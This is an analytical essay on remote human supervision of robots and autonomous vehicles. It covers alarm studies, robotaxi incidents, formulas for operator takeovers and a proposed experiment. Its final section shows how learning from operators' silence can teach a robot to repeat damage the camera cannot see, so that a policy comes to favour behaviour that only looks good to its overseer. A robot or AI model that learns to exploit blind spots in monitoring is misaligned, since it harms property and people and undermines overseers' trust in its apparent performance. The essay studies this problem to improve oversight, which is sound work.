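An alarm can help an operator who is not watching the robot at the critical moment. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people supervise a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while also checking the labels it gave to objects. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions. One had no alarms, one had alarms based on fixed rules (such as the robot barely moving for 12 seconds), and one had alarms from a learned model that predicted when help would be useful.

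| Average result | No alarms | Fixed rules | Learned alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Number of alarms | — | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alarms followed by an intervention and progress | — | 47% | 63% |
| Workload, out of 100 | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned alarms clearly helped people explore more with less effort. But the researchers measured progress, not safety, and they couldn't use their logs to reliably compare results by type of failure. They also trained the model largely on exploration progress, so it might not raise an alarm if a robot explored quickly while scraping its side along a wall.

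### Late alarms and false alarms

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, examined whether alarms come early enough to be useful. They saved the state of simulated robots throughout each attempt, then restarted from those points to see whether the task could still succeed. Of 66 failures by one policy, only 14 had any point from which continuing gave at least an even chance of success. A scripted recovery motion raised the total to 34. When the robot later dropped an object, the last point from which continuing had a good chance of success typically came 34 steps before the drop, so intervening only after a visible mistake could be too late.

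One alarm in the study went off when the gripper stopped making progress. The researchers set it to give false alarms in 5% of successful attempts, but the rate in new tests was 7.25%. The policy failed in 13.7% of attempts, and the alarm detected 87.9% of those failures. In 1,000 attempts, that would mean about 120 correct alarms and 63 false ones, so roughly a third of the alarms would be false. Another detector, also set for 5%, had a false-alarm rate of 26.5%.

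Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated that even a detector that caught every failure instantly would do more harm than good if it raised false alarms in more than about 2% to 3% of successful attempts. This assumes that every alarm stops and resets the robot. A human operator can dismiss a false alarm with less disruption, but may start to ignore alarms if too many are false.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses past successful runs to set an alarm threshold that changes over the course of a task. This keeps false alarms below a chosen rate, provided that new runs resemble the old ones. The guarantee doesn't limit how many failures the alarm misses.

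### When the policy is confidently wrong

Displays of uncertainty have a more basic weakness, because a policy can be wrong even when its measured uncertainty is low. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) measures how well the unexecuted part of one action chunk matches the next chunk. The two usually agree in successful runs and can diverge sharply in failing ones. But policy B in the soup example could produce consistent chunks because it hasn't detected the person whose presence should change its plan. Its display would then show high confidence, which might make the operator less likely to check.

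A separate monitor could help if it detected what the policy missed. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a visual failure detector with a model that predicts the consequences of proposed actions before the robot executes them. This could in principle warn that the pan would hit the person if they leaned forward, but only if the monitor detected the person and its predictions included that movement.

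Showing everything at once could also overload operators, as extra camera views can. One of the people Senaratne and colleagues interviewed said that people supervising many robots can't follow each in detail. A more selective display could keep motor temperatures in the background until one became dangerous and, if it could detect people, show the planned path whenever the arm moved near someone.

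## What do incidents with remotely assisted vehicles show?

Most of the evidence on missing cues comes from experiments. The best public record of remote operators' mistakes in everyday service comes from driverless vehicles, which operate on public roads under federal reporting rules.

The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) set out the rules until a third amended order replaced it in June 2025. The reports contain fixed data fields and a short narrative by the company. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates selected incidents. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* links to the probable cause and public evidence file for completed cases.

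Cameras also help bring incidents to light. Koopman explains in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports of robotaxis passing stopped school buses come from Austin, Texas, because buses there carry enforcement cameras. Atlanta relies on people who happen to catch a robotaxi passing a bus. When a robot arm cracks a plate in someone's kitchen, there is usually no public record.

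### Help on request

The robotaxi company Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty for some 3,000 vehicles, according to the Axios article *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. With about one agent for every 43 vehicles, the agents cannot watch every vehicle at once. They mostly respond to requests for help from the vehicles.

Someone who continuously watches a robot arm might notice a hazard that the policy missed. A Waymo agent has less chance to do this, because a vehicle does not request help with a hazard it has not detected. The agent may also lack context for the scene, having just helped a different car on a different street.

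Mistakes are easier to trace in this arrangement because the log can record the question, the answer and the time, rather than only the absence of a takeover. The vehicle cases are therefore good evidence that remote operators make mistakes, but we can learn little from them about what an operator's silence means.

### The Austin school bus

NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the clearest case of a wrong answer. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo vehicle coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it, as Texas law requires.

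Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo vehicle sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane next to the Waymo vehicle before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo vehicle then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, and nobody crashed.

The preliminary report doesn't describe what the agent's display showed. The NTSB has not yet published its final report, which Koopman expected to take 12 to 24 months.

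The agent may have lacked information, either because the flashing lights were dark in the frames the agent saw or because compression blurred the stop arms. But the agent may also have had a clear picture and either misread it or taken the passing cars as a sign that the bus was not loading.

It seems unlikely that the agent lacked a US driver's license or received outdated information over a slow connection, two possibilities the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks about. Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licenses applies to its overseas agents, and this one was in Michigan. The bus had its stop arms out the whole time, so Waymo's usual delay of a fraction of a second would not have mattered, although a frozen picture might have mattered.

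Another reason to be cautious about blaming the display is that five other drivers passed the same bus with a direct view of it. Some may have seen the signals and ignored them, but a direct view evidently did not guarantee the right decision.

It is also unclear how many similar incidents involved an agent. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta another six. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software over a defect that could make vehicles pass a school bus after slowing or stopping. The company said it had already updated every affected vehicle by mid-November.

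Most of the incidents that NHTSA identified happened after that update, and in November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. The software alone may have caused many of these incidents. The NTSB is also looking into a later incident in Austin on March 25, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

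### Five crashes with a Tesla operator driving

Tesla's remote operators can drive the company's robotaxis at low speed, and federal data now include five crashes that happened while they were doing so. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes the first three:

| Crash | Why the car needed help | What the operator hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
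| Austin, July 2025 | The software would not move forward | A metal fence, after mounting a curb | 8 mph (13 km/h) |
| Austin, January 2026 | A safety monitor in the car asked for help with navigation | A construction barricade | 9 mph (14 km/h) |
| Houston, May 2026 (reported in July) | The car had stopped on a dead-end road | A "hidden tree stump" on a grassy slope | 2 mph (3 km/h) |

*Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) reported two more in October. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter analysis of the federal data, found that in four of the five narratives the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took control. The fifth gives no reason for the takeover. Operators therefore seem to take over mostly in awkward places that the software could not handle, which probably makes their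 driving look worse than it would on an ordinary street.

These crashes were hard to find at first. Tesla kept its crash narratives confidential until May 2026. The reports on the fence and barricade crashes also did not list a remote operator in the field for who was driving, so searching only that field would have missed both.

The narratives do not show that missing information caused any of the crashes. The Houston crash is the most suggestive case, because Tesla describes the stump as hidden. But tall grass could have hidden the stump from a driver in the car as well as from a camera, and Tesla has an interest in describing it as hard to see.

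A fence and a barricade are usually easy to see. The operators may have misjudged the distance on a flat screen, reacted to a delayed picture, or simply steered badly. To tell which happened, investigators would need the video as the operator received it, the operator's commands, and the delay at the time.

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that both Austin cars also had a safety monitor aboard but no passengers. The monitors could see the street directly but did not prevent the crashes. They may have seen the danger too late, assumed the operator had seen it, or had no quick way to stop the car.

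Waymo and Zoox have filed more than 2,700 crash reports since 2021, and Motorhead found none in which a remote operator was driving. These companies generally have remote operators give advice instead of driving, so the finding doesn't show that their operators drive better. Waymo does let specially trained staff move a stuck vehicle at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles, but told Markey it had never used this function outside training. A search of crash reports could also easily miss bad advice when there was no collision, as in the Austin school bus incident.

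### What remote staff saw after a pedestrian was hit

The best-known case of remote staff receiving incomplete information involves the robotaxi company Cruise. In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over by itself and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, reported in January 2024 that the first video clips the company's staff received showed the collision but ended before the dragging. Someone who saw only those clips could have judged the vehicle much less harshly, concluding that it had stopped after hitting a person who was thrown in front of it.

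The software decided within seconds to pull the vehicle over, leaving remote staff little chance to prevent it. They did not order the pullover, so it was not an operator's error.

In a later crash in Santa Monica, California, a Waymo vehicle hit a child, who then walked to the curb with minor injuries. The NTSB reports that the vehicle stopped in its lane almost immediately. An agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the vehicle to the curb. Having the vehicle wait for a person's instruction before it moves again could prevent another dragging like the one in San Francisco, but only if the agent can see whether anyone is under or beside the vehicle.

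### Why there is no error rate

To know how often remote operators make mistakes, we would need to divide their mistakes by the number of times they helped:

error rate = harmful or wrong interventions / all interventions

Markey asked seven companies how often their operators assist vehicles, and all seven refused to say. If Tesla's operators have taken control 100 times, five crashes would be an alarming rate of 5%. If they have done so 100,000 times, the rate would be 0.005%, which might be quite good.

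As Lambert points out, every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision. But the data consist of crash reports, so a takeover that went well would not appear in them.

Distance driven is a poor substitute for the missing number. Tesla's fully driverless fleet covered nearly 2 million miles through September 2026 and accounted for three of the five crashes, but operators may have driven only a tiny part of that distance.

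The number of wrong answers remote agents have given is unknown. NHTSA mentioned "a large number" of school bus incidents in its public filing but withheld the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo vehicles commit school bus violations perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, but this estimate covers the whole system and can't separate the agents' errors from the software's.

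Even a complete error rate would not show how often operators lacked information. Someone would have to check, for each error, whether a cue had reached the operator's screen in time.

### Can the vehicle refuse bad advice?

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo wrote that its driving system "can also reject [remote assistance] suggestions if it deems it appropriate". But in Austin, the vehicle accepted a wrong answer and broke the law.

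The companies' claim is more plausible for some kinds of advice than for others. A vehicle can reject an agent's instruction to drive through a wall because its sensors can detect the wall. But if it requests help because its software can't confidently determine whether a bus has active signals, it has little basis for overruling the agent's answer.

Suppose the vehicle initially thinks there is a 60% chance that the signals are active, and assumes that agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. (These numbers are only for illustration, since Waymo has not published how its software weighs an answer.) After a "No", Bayes' rule gives:

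P(active | "No") = (0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.95) ≈ 0.07

The chance falls from 60% to about 7%, and the vehicle might reasonably drive on if it trusted that number.

Now suppose the agent's picture is too poor to show the signals, and agents with such a picture say "No" 95% of the time whether or not the signals are active:

P(active | "No") = (0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.95) = 0.60

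The answer carries no information, and the vehicle should stay where it is. But if the software has no record of what the agent could see, it will treat the "No" as coming from someone who is right 95% of the time. Letting agents answer "I can't tell" would help. The preliminary report doesn't specify whether the agent in Austin had that option.

A vehicle could also require stronger evidence when a mistake would be much worse than a delay, as when it could kill a child by passing a school bus but would lose a minute or so by waiting.

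### From vehicles to arms and humanoids

Some of this applies fairly directly to other robots. A robot arm might send its operator the question "Is the shelf clear?", and an operator who can't see a glass at the back might answer yes. The robot could then be more dangerous than if it had sent no question, because it would treat the answer as confirmation. It might still detect the glass with its own cameras, but if the operator sees only the feeds from those cameras, both could miss it.

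The Tesla crashes are also relevant to humanoids whose operators take over for difficult chores. Those operators would often start in a situation that the policy could not handle, perhaps with the robot wedged between a chair and a table. Moving slowly limits the damage, but even at 2 mph a robot travels 90 cm in a second, far enough to knock over a lamp.

Error rates for remotely assisted vehicles would not apply to home robots even if the companies published them. A vehicle collision is a fairly clear sign that something went wrong, because cars are rarely supposed to touch anything. But a robot arm touches things all day, and a harmful squeeze may differ from a normal one only in force. Traffic law covers what a vehicle should do at a stopped school bus, but there is no similar rule for how hard to hold a wine glass. A reporting system for home robots that copied the one for vehicles would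 therefore miss much of the harm, unless it also recorded contact forces and damage that owners found later.

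## How often does non-intervention reflect missing information?

To estimate how often operators don't intervene because they lack information, we first need to describe what makes them take over. Researchers who train robots on takeovers have written such descriptions as formulas, partly to run experiments with simulated supervisors. The two formulas below both assume that the supervisor knows the robot's true situation.

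### Two formulas for a takeover

In *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the robot's reward depends only on when people take over. The step just before a takeover earns −1 and every other step earns 0, so the policy learns to avoid whatever makes people take over. The method rests on the idea that people often find it easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well.

For their simulations, Luo and colleagues built an artificial supervisor that compares the values of two actions. The value Q(s, a) estimates how well the task will go if the robot takes action a in state s. Higher is better, unlike in the cost function of Expert Intervention Learning (EIL). If a_h is the supervisor's preferred action and a_r is the robot's:

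- P(takeover) = β if Q(s, a_h) > Q(s, a_r) + δ
- P(takeover) = 1 − β otherwise

Here δ is a margin and β is close to 1, such as 0.95. The supervisor usually takes over when their own action is better than the robot's by more than δ, and occasionally takes over when it isn't.

The timing of takeovers mattered a lot. In a task where a simulated robot hand turns a pen, policies trained with this supervisor scored 78 on average, compared with 35 when takeovers were random (100 matches a reference expert). Luo and colleagues acknowledge that real people may not follow the formula, so they also had a person supervise a real arm. After six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes, the arm inserted a peg every time.

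Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, share EIL's premise that silence means the robot's actions are good enough. In their model, people decide before they see the robot's next action, so they compare their own action with what they expect the robot to do:

P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a_r)] − c)

The term E[Q(s, a_r)] is the average value of the actions the person expects from the robot, and c is the effort of taking over. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. (The full model also averages over the actions the person might choose.)

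Korkmaz and Bıyık illustrate this with a robot moving quickly toward a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. A person who expects it to hit the jar will probably step in, but is less likely to do so if the jar is plastic, because less is at stake.

### Adding the display to the formulas

Both formulas use the true state s, but a remote operator can respond only to the observation o that reaches them. We therefore replace each action's true value with its expected value given o, and the second formula becomes:

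P(takeover | o) = Φ(E[Q(s, a_h) | o] − E[Q(s, a_r) | o] − c)

Suppose the operator's own action, slowing down, always has a value of 5. The action they expect from the robot has a value of 1 if a glass jar is in the way, 4 if the jar is plastic and 5 if there is no jar. Suppose also that δ and c are both 2 and β is 0.95. In the last row of the table, a box hides a glass jar from the camera, and the operator thinks there is a 10% chance that something breakable is behind the box.

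| Situation | Expected gap in value, given the display | Chance of takeover, RLIF | Chance of takeover, MILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass jar in view | 4 | 95% | 98% |
| Plastic jar in view | 1 | 5% | 16% |
| Clearly no jar | 0 | 5% | 2% |
| Glass jar hidden by a box | 0.4 | 5% | 5% |

When the jar is hidden behind the box, the original formulas would use the true gap of 4 and predict a takeover at least 95% of the time. But the operator would take over only about 5% of the time, the same rate as if nothing were behind the box.

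Because the box hides the jar, the operator's silence gives no reason to change the odds of a collision. A learning system that used the original MILE formula would still divide those odds by 43, because under that formula silence is 43 times as likely when there is no jar as when the robot is about to hit one.

### Three steps to a takeover

These formulas combine everything that can prevent a takeover into a single probability. To find out how much of the silence comes from missing information, it helps to split that probability into steps. When a stretch of behavior is unsafe, the operator has to receive a cue, notice it and act on it:

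P(takeover | unsafe) = v × n × t

- v is the share of unsafe stretches in which a cue is available in time to act on it.
- n is the share of those available cues that the operator notices.
- t is the share of noticed cues that lead the operator to take over instead of tolerating the behavior.

Each share covers only the stretches that got past the previous step, so the formula doesn't require the three to be independent. It leaves out cases where the operator takes over for some other reason during a hidden fault, but these should be rare if operators seldom take over without a cue.

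Nobody knows the real values for any robot. For illustration, suppose that v = 0.6, n = 0.9 and t = 0.8. The operator then takes over in 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 43.2% of unsafe stretches, and the other 56.8% pass without a takeover. Suppose also that 5% of all stretches are unsafe and that 98% of safe stretches pass without a takeover. Out of 10,000 stretches:

| Stretch | Number | Share of unsafe stretches without a takeover |
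|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, no cue available | 200 | 70% |
| Unsafe, cue not noticed | 30 | 11% |
| Unsafe, cue noticed but tolerated | 54 | 19% |
| Unsafe, operator takes over | 216 | — |
| Safe, no takeover | 9,310 | — |
| Safe, operator takes over anyway | 190 | — |

There is no takeover in 9,594 stretches. About 3% of these (284) are unsafe, and about 2% (200) are unsafe with no cue available.

### Why there are several answers

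"How often does non-intervention reflect missing information?" could mean at least three different things, and the same 10,000 stretches give a different answer to each:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many of the unsafe stretches that passed without a takeover lacked a cue? | 70% |
| How much of all non-intervention was unsafe and lacked a cue? | 2% |
| During how much of all non-intervention would a fault have been hidden from the operator? | 41% |

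The 70% is most useful for deciding whether to spend money on better cameras or on training operators. The 2% is the share of "acceptable" labels that are wrong for a reason that more attention could not fix.

The 41% figure depends on the assumption that the display would also have hidden a fault in 40% of the safe stretches. The labels for those stretches are correct only because nothing happened to go wrong, since the operator would not have intervened even if a fault had occurred. The figure matters most to someone who wants to use a lack of interventions as evidence that a robot is safe.

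The 2% also depends heavily on how good the policy is. With the same operator and display:

| Share of all stretches that are unsafe | Share of non-intervention that is unsafe | Share that is unsafe with no cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 12.7% | 8.9% |

A policy early in training could therefore produce many times more false approvals than a finished one, even though the 70% would stay the same.

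The percentage of a session counted as unsafe also depends on the length of the stretches the log is divided into, so it means little unless we know what length the researchers used. If a robot makes one unsafe contact lasting two seconds in a ten-minute session, 0.3% of the session is unsafe when we count by the second and 10% when we count by the minute.

### Why logs cannot separate the causes

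Suppose the display is much better than in the first example, so that v = 0.9, but the operator is less attentive or more tolerant, so that n × t = 0.48. The takeover rate is 0.9 × 0.48 = 43.2%, the same as before.

| | Worse display | Better display |
|---|---|---|
| Cue available (v) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Operator notices and acts (n × t) | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Unsafe stretches with a takeover | 43.2% | 43.2% |
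| Unsafe stretches without a takeover that lacked a cue | 70% | 18% |

The two logs would look alike, but better cameras would help much more in the first case and better supervision would help more in the second. A takeover rate of 43.2% is compatible with any v from 0.432 to 1, so missing cues could explain all, some or none of the missed takeovers. Collecting more logs would make the takeover rate more precise but would not narrow this range.

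The same ambiguity affects MILE's effort term. The operator who can't see the glass jar takes over about 5% of the time. An operator who sees the jar clearly but finds taking over a great effort (c = 5.6 instead of 2) would take over just as often. Korkmaz and Bıyık set c by hand, and in their simulations chose it to keep the takeover rate below 30%.

In practice, the log doesn't even contain the 43.2%, because nobody has counted the unsafe stretches that passed without a takeover. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, describe the same problem in medical records, which list the diseases doctors have diagnosed but usually not the ones a patient doesn't have. A patient with no diabetes diagnosis may be healthy or may never have seen a doctor.

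In such data, the share of cases with a label is the share of true cases multiplied by the chance that a true case gets a label. For robots, a true case is an unsafe stretch and a takeover is its label. Even if someone had already removed the unnecessary takeovers, the 216 that remain in the example (2.16% of all stretches) would have more than one explanation:

- 5% of stretches are unsafe and operators catch 43.2% of them, so 284 go uncaught.
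- 2.4% of stretches are unsafe and operators catch 90% of them, so only 24 go uncaught.

Bekker and Davis explain that learning from this kind of data requires an extra assumption. A common one is that the labeled cases are a random sample of all true cases. This is implausible for remote operation, because a fixed camera repeatedly hides the same kinds of faults. A more plausible assumption is that true cases are less likely to be labeled when they resemble harmless ones, just as diseases with few symptoms are less likely to be diagnosed.

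Pronovost and colleagues object to training robots simply to avoid takeovers for a related reason. Such training works reliably only if the takeovers contain enough information to single out the right behavior, an assumption they call "neither stated nor satisfied in many practical settings". They measure this information by how much true performance varies among the policies that provoke the fewest takeovers. If a supervisor steps in at every departure from the best action, that group contains only the best policy, but if the supervisor reacts to just one specific mistake, it also contains many bad ones. Every fault the display hides moves a supervisor closer to the second situation. A log alone can't show how far, because the measure requires knowing the true quality of each policy.

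### What studies of real supervisors have found

Nobody seems to have measured directly how much non-intervention reflects missing information. But several experiments provide evidence about parts of the formula.

The shape-sorting experiment by Wang and colleagues probably gives the best estimate of n × t. Participants stood beside the robot arm and watched for obvious failures, such as the arm moving toward a hole of the wrong color, so v was presumably close to 1. They left about 3% to 11% of failures uncorrected, which puts n × t at roughly 0.89 to 0.97.

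These people had unusually good reasons to pay attention, because the researchers told them that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded. They also missed more failures in the first half of the session than in the second. A remote operator on a long shift might do considerably worse. Still, if remote operators caught only 43% of similar failures, it would be hard to attribute that to inattention and tolerance alone.

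Korkmaz and Bıyık tested their formula with ten people who supervised a real robot arm as it tried to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. People intervened about 30% to 40% of the time. The formula predicted interventions better than a neural network or always predicting that nobody would intervene, so the comparison of values seems to capture part of how people decide.

However, the study didn't vary what people could see or test why they didn't intervene. A formula can predict most takeovers correctly and still be wrong about the reasons for non-intervention, because people take over for problems they can see. Hidden faults may be too rare to affect the formula's accuracy much.

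### Same display, different operators

The tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues is closer to remote supervision. The researchers recorded the robot's runs in advance, so all 27 participants saw the same events until they intervened. Differences in timing therefore had to come from the participants rather than the cues they received.

Novices stepped in sooner than more experienced participants, some of whom waited on purpose. One participant with intermediate experience gave the robot 10 to 20 seconds when it got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. So if a robot has been stuck for ten seconds and its operator has not intervened, an experienced operator may well be giving it a chance to recover, while a novice may be more likely not to have noticed.

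Operators' confidence ratings might not show whose decisions not to intervene can be trusted. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence in their interventions, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10 and experienced operators 6.8. But when Jiang and colleagues simulated what happened after the interventions, those by novices did not help the robot explore significantly more than it would have alone, while those by the other two groups did.

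One of the four missions contained a subtle failure. At an intersection, the robot chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few participants recognized and corrected the error. The map on the screen showed the tunnels, so most participants probably had a cue that they either did not notice or did not act on.

But we can't treat this as a miss rate, because the failure came near the end of the mission and each run stopped as soon as the participant intervened. Participants who intervened earlier never saw the robot make the wrong choice.

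### Takeovers follow stalled progress

*Q-OIL* records in more detail when people take over. Eight people familiar with teleoperation supervised simulated robot arms on three tasks, in 24 training runs totaling about 200,000 time steps.

The researchers first compared the value of the robot's action with that of the best available action, as RLIF's formula does. The comparison came out nearly the same whether or not people were intervening. They then looked at how much the robot's prospects had improved over the previous k steps. This progress was lower before takeovers than at other times, for every participant and every task. They therefore proposed a different formula, in which V(s_t) is the value of the robot's situation at time t:

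- P(takeover) = α if V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ
- P(takeover) = β otherwise

Here α is the chance of a takeover when progress has stalled and β is the chance when it hasn't. The researchers tested this rule on data they had not used to set it up:

| Rule for predicting a takeover | Predictions that were correct | Takeovers it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| At random, as often as people took over | 8% | 8% |
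| The robot's action is clearly worse than the best one | 11% | 45% |
| Progress has stalled | 18% | 61% |

Stalled progress was the best predictor of a takeover, but more than four in five of the takeovers it predicted did not happen. Much of why people do or don't intervene remains unexplained.

The instructions probably also influenced the result. The researchers asked participants to intervene when they judged the robot unsuccessful or making too little progress, so it isn't surprising that they did. A group asked to prevent damage might have behaved differently.

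The study also can't show whether people overlooked unsafe behavior, because its measure of value reflects only whether the robot completes the task. The researchers calculated progress from the simulator's true state, while participants had only two camera views. When people don't intervene, it is probably often because the robot seems to be making progress, which doesn't mean that it is behaving safely.

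### Failures that people missed or caught late

Two other studies suggest that people sometimes fail to notice problems. In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026), people could press a button when a service robot went wrong, but some did not notice its failure and sent no feedback. The researchers expect people to catch fewer failures in realistic settings, where they don't watch the robot constantly.

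In Jiang and colleagues' later outdoor study of alarms, participants relied mainly on visible signs, such as the robot stopping, slowing down or returning to places it had already explored. They found alarms most helpful when they were busy checking the robot's object labels. This suggests that n falls when operators have other work. But an alarm can also give the operator new information, which raises v, so we can't tell from the benefit of alarms how much each term contributed.

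A third study, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), tested monitors that read a policy's internal activity. On a stove task with a real robot, the best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt, with one false alarm in eight successes. The policy's internal activity evidently contained early signs of failure that the operator either couldn't see or hadn't yet acted on. The two-second gap could reflect missing information, slow reactions, patience or a mixture of all three.

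### How to measure it directly

Researchers could measure the share by planting faults, varying what operators see, and then replaying the missed faults to the same people.

Researchers would start by recording robot runs that contain known faults among many safe stretches. For example, the robot's elbow could scrape a glass outside the camera's view, or its gripper could squeeze a cup too hard. They would need a definition of "unsafe" that doesn't depend on the operator's opinion, such as a force limit or visible damage afterwards. Because they planted the faults, they would know how many went uncaught, which they couldn't learn from an ordinary log.

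Next, they would randomly assign each operator one of two displays for each fault. One is the ordinary remote display. The other adds more cameras, contact forces and the robot's planned motion, and has no noticeable delay. If operators took over in 43.2% of unsafe stretches with the ordinary display and 72% with the full one, and if the full display always provided a cue, then:

v = 0.432 / 0.72 = 0.6

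This calculation assumes that operators are equally attentive and tolerant with both displays, but extra views compete for attention and may make operators less attentive. If the full display lowered n from 0.9 to 0.75, operators using it would take over in only 60% of unsafe stretches. The researchers would then calculate v as 0.72 and underestimate how often cues were missing.

The replays provide a second estimate. After the session, each operator would watch the faults they had let pass, first on the original display and then with the full sensor data, and say each time whether they would take over.

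| Original display | Full sensor data | Likely reason for the earlier silence |
|---|---|---|
| Would take over | Would take over | A cue was available but the operator did not notice it |
| Would not take over | Would take over | No cue was available |
| Would not take over | Would not take over | The operator tolerates this behavior |

Hindsight is the main weakness of this method. People who know they are reviewing their own mistakes will look harder and may claim they would have acted. The researchers could mix in safe stretches to see how often people want to take over when they don't need to. They should also play the video at normal speed, without pausing or zooming, so that a cue doesn't count as available just because someone could find it in a frozen frame.

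A cue can also appear too late to be useful. To check this, the researchers could restart a simulation from the moment the cue reached the screen and add a takeover after a normal reaction time. If the harm still happened, the cue came too late to count as available. Jiang and colleagues used a similar method to test whether help was useful. They replayed 40 simulated robot states with and without an intervention, and the robot explored an average of 7.7 square meters more with the intervention.

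The experiment would be demanding but feasible. With 500 faults, 284 of them uncaught, the researchers could estimate a 70% share to within about 5 percentage points, though the estimate would be somewhat less precise because each person contributes many responses. Twenty operators would each need to see 25 faults. If every stretch lasted 30 seconds and 5% were unsafe, each operator would have to watch for just over four hours. Making 20% of stretches unsafe would cut this to about an hour, but operators who see so many faults would probably become more alert than they are at work.

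The result would also depend on which faults the researchers planted. Suppose operators receive a cue for 95% of dropped objects but only 30% of elbow collisions. In an experiment with equal numbers of each, v would be about 0.63. In a kitchen where nine out of ten faults are drops and the rest are elbow collisions, it would be about 0.89. The researchers would need to report v separately for each kind of fault, so that others could recalculate it for the mix of faults their own robots make.

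## What does a robot learn where nobody could see?

A scrape that an operator misses does damage once, unless a learning system records it as acceptable. Then every robot with the same policy may repeat the damage each time it does the task.

### From one silence to a habit

Suppose a robot arm is putting plates into a cupboard while an operator watches through a camera on the robot's head. On the quickest path, the forearm scrapes the cupboard's frame, but the open door hides the frame from the camera. The operator sees a plate arrive neatly on the shelf and doesn't take over.

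Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) treats a lack of intervention as approval. If an operator doesn't intervene because they can't see a scrape, EIL labels the scrape as good enough and retrains its cost function to match. Because the policy picks the action with the lowest cost, the robot can learn to repeat the scrape.

Suppose the scraping movement had a cost of 0.4 before the episode and a wider movement had a cost of 0.6, so the policy chose to scrape by a margin of only 0.2. Training pushes the cost of scraping down to the threshold of 0. If the cost of the wider movement stays at 0.6, the margin grows to 0.6. The next episode will probably contain the same scrape, which again nobody sees, and add more good-enough labels.

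Spencer and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds of training, EIL finds a policy that does nearly as well as possible according to its labels. This guarantee doesn't help when the labels are wrong.

Operators will probably take over when the forearm scrapes something in view. Those takeovers could also teach the robot to keep clear of the hidden frame if the cost function depends on a few general features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. But a large neural network may be able to fit both kinds of label, so that the robot keeps clear of things in view and scrapes things out of view. To do this, the network needs only sensor readings that differ between the two places, not a representation of the camera.

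*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) studies a related problem, in which a learner receives rewards in some situations but not in others. A model of the reward can help fill the gaps, but it can also extend rewards to situations where they don't apply, which could lead to unsafe behavior. The learner in that setting has a record of where feedback was missing, whereas EIL records missing feedback as approval.

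### A slow path and a scraping path

In the cupboard example, suppose that putting a plate away is worth 10. A slow path in full view of the camera subtracts 1 for lost time, and the fast path subtracts 3 for damage to the frame.

| Path | True value | Value as it looks on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, in full view | 9 | 9 |
| Fast, scraping the hidden frame | 7 | 10 |

Under a common model of human choice, people who compare recordings of the two paths will prefer the fast one with probability 1/(1 + e^−(10−9)), or 73%. If they could see the frame, the probability would be 1/(1 + e^−(7−9)), or 12%.

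Suppose the robot starts by taking the scraping path 10% of the time. Many training methods make high-scoring behavior gradually more common. In a simple version, each round multiplies the odds of the scraping path by e^d, where d is its score minus the score of the slow path:

| Rounds of training | Share of scraping, trained on appearances | Share of scraping, trained on true values |
|---|---|---|
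| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 23% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 45% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 69% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 86% | Under 0.01% |

The robot comes to scrape the frame on most runs only because the scraping path has a higher score. It has no intention to deceive, and the calculation includes no information about what the operator can see.

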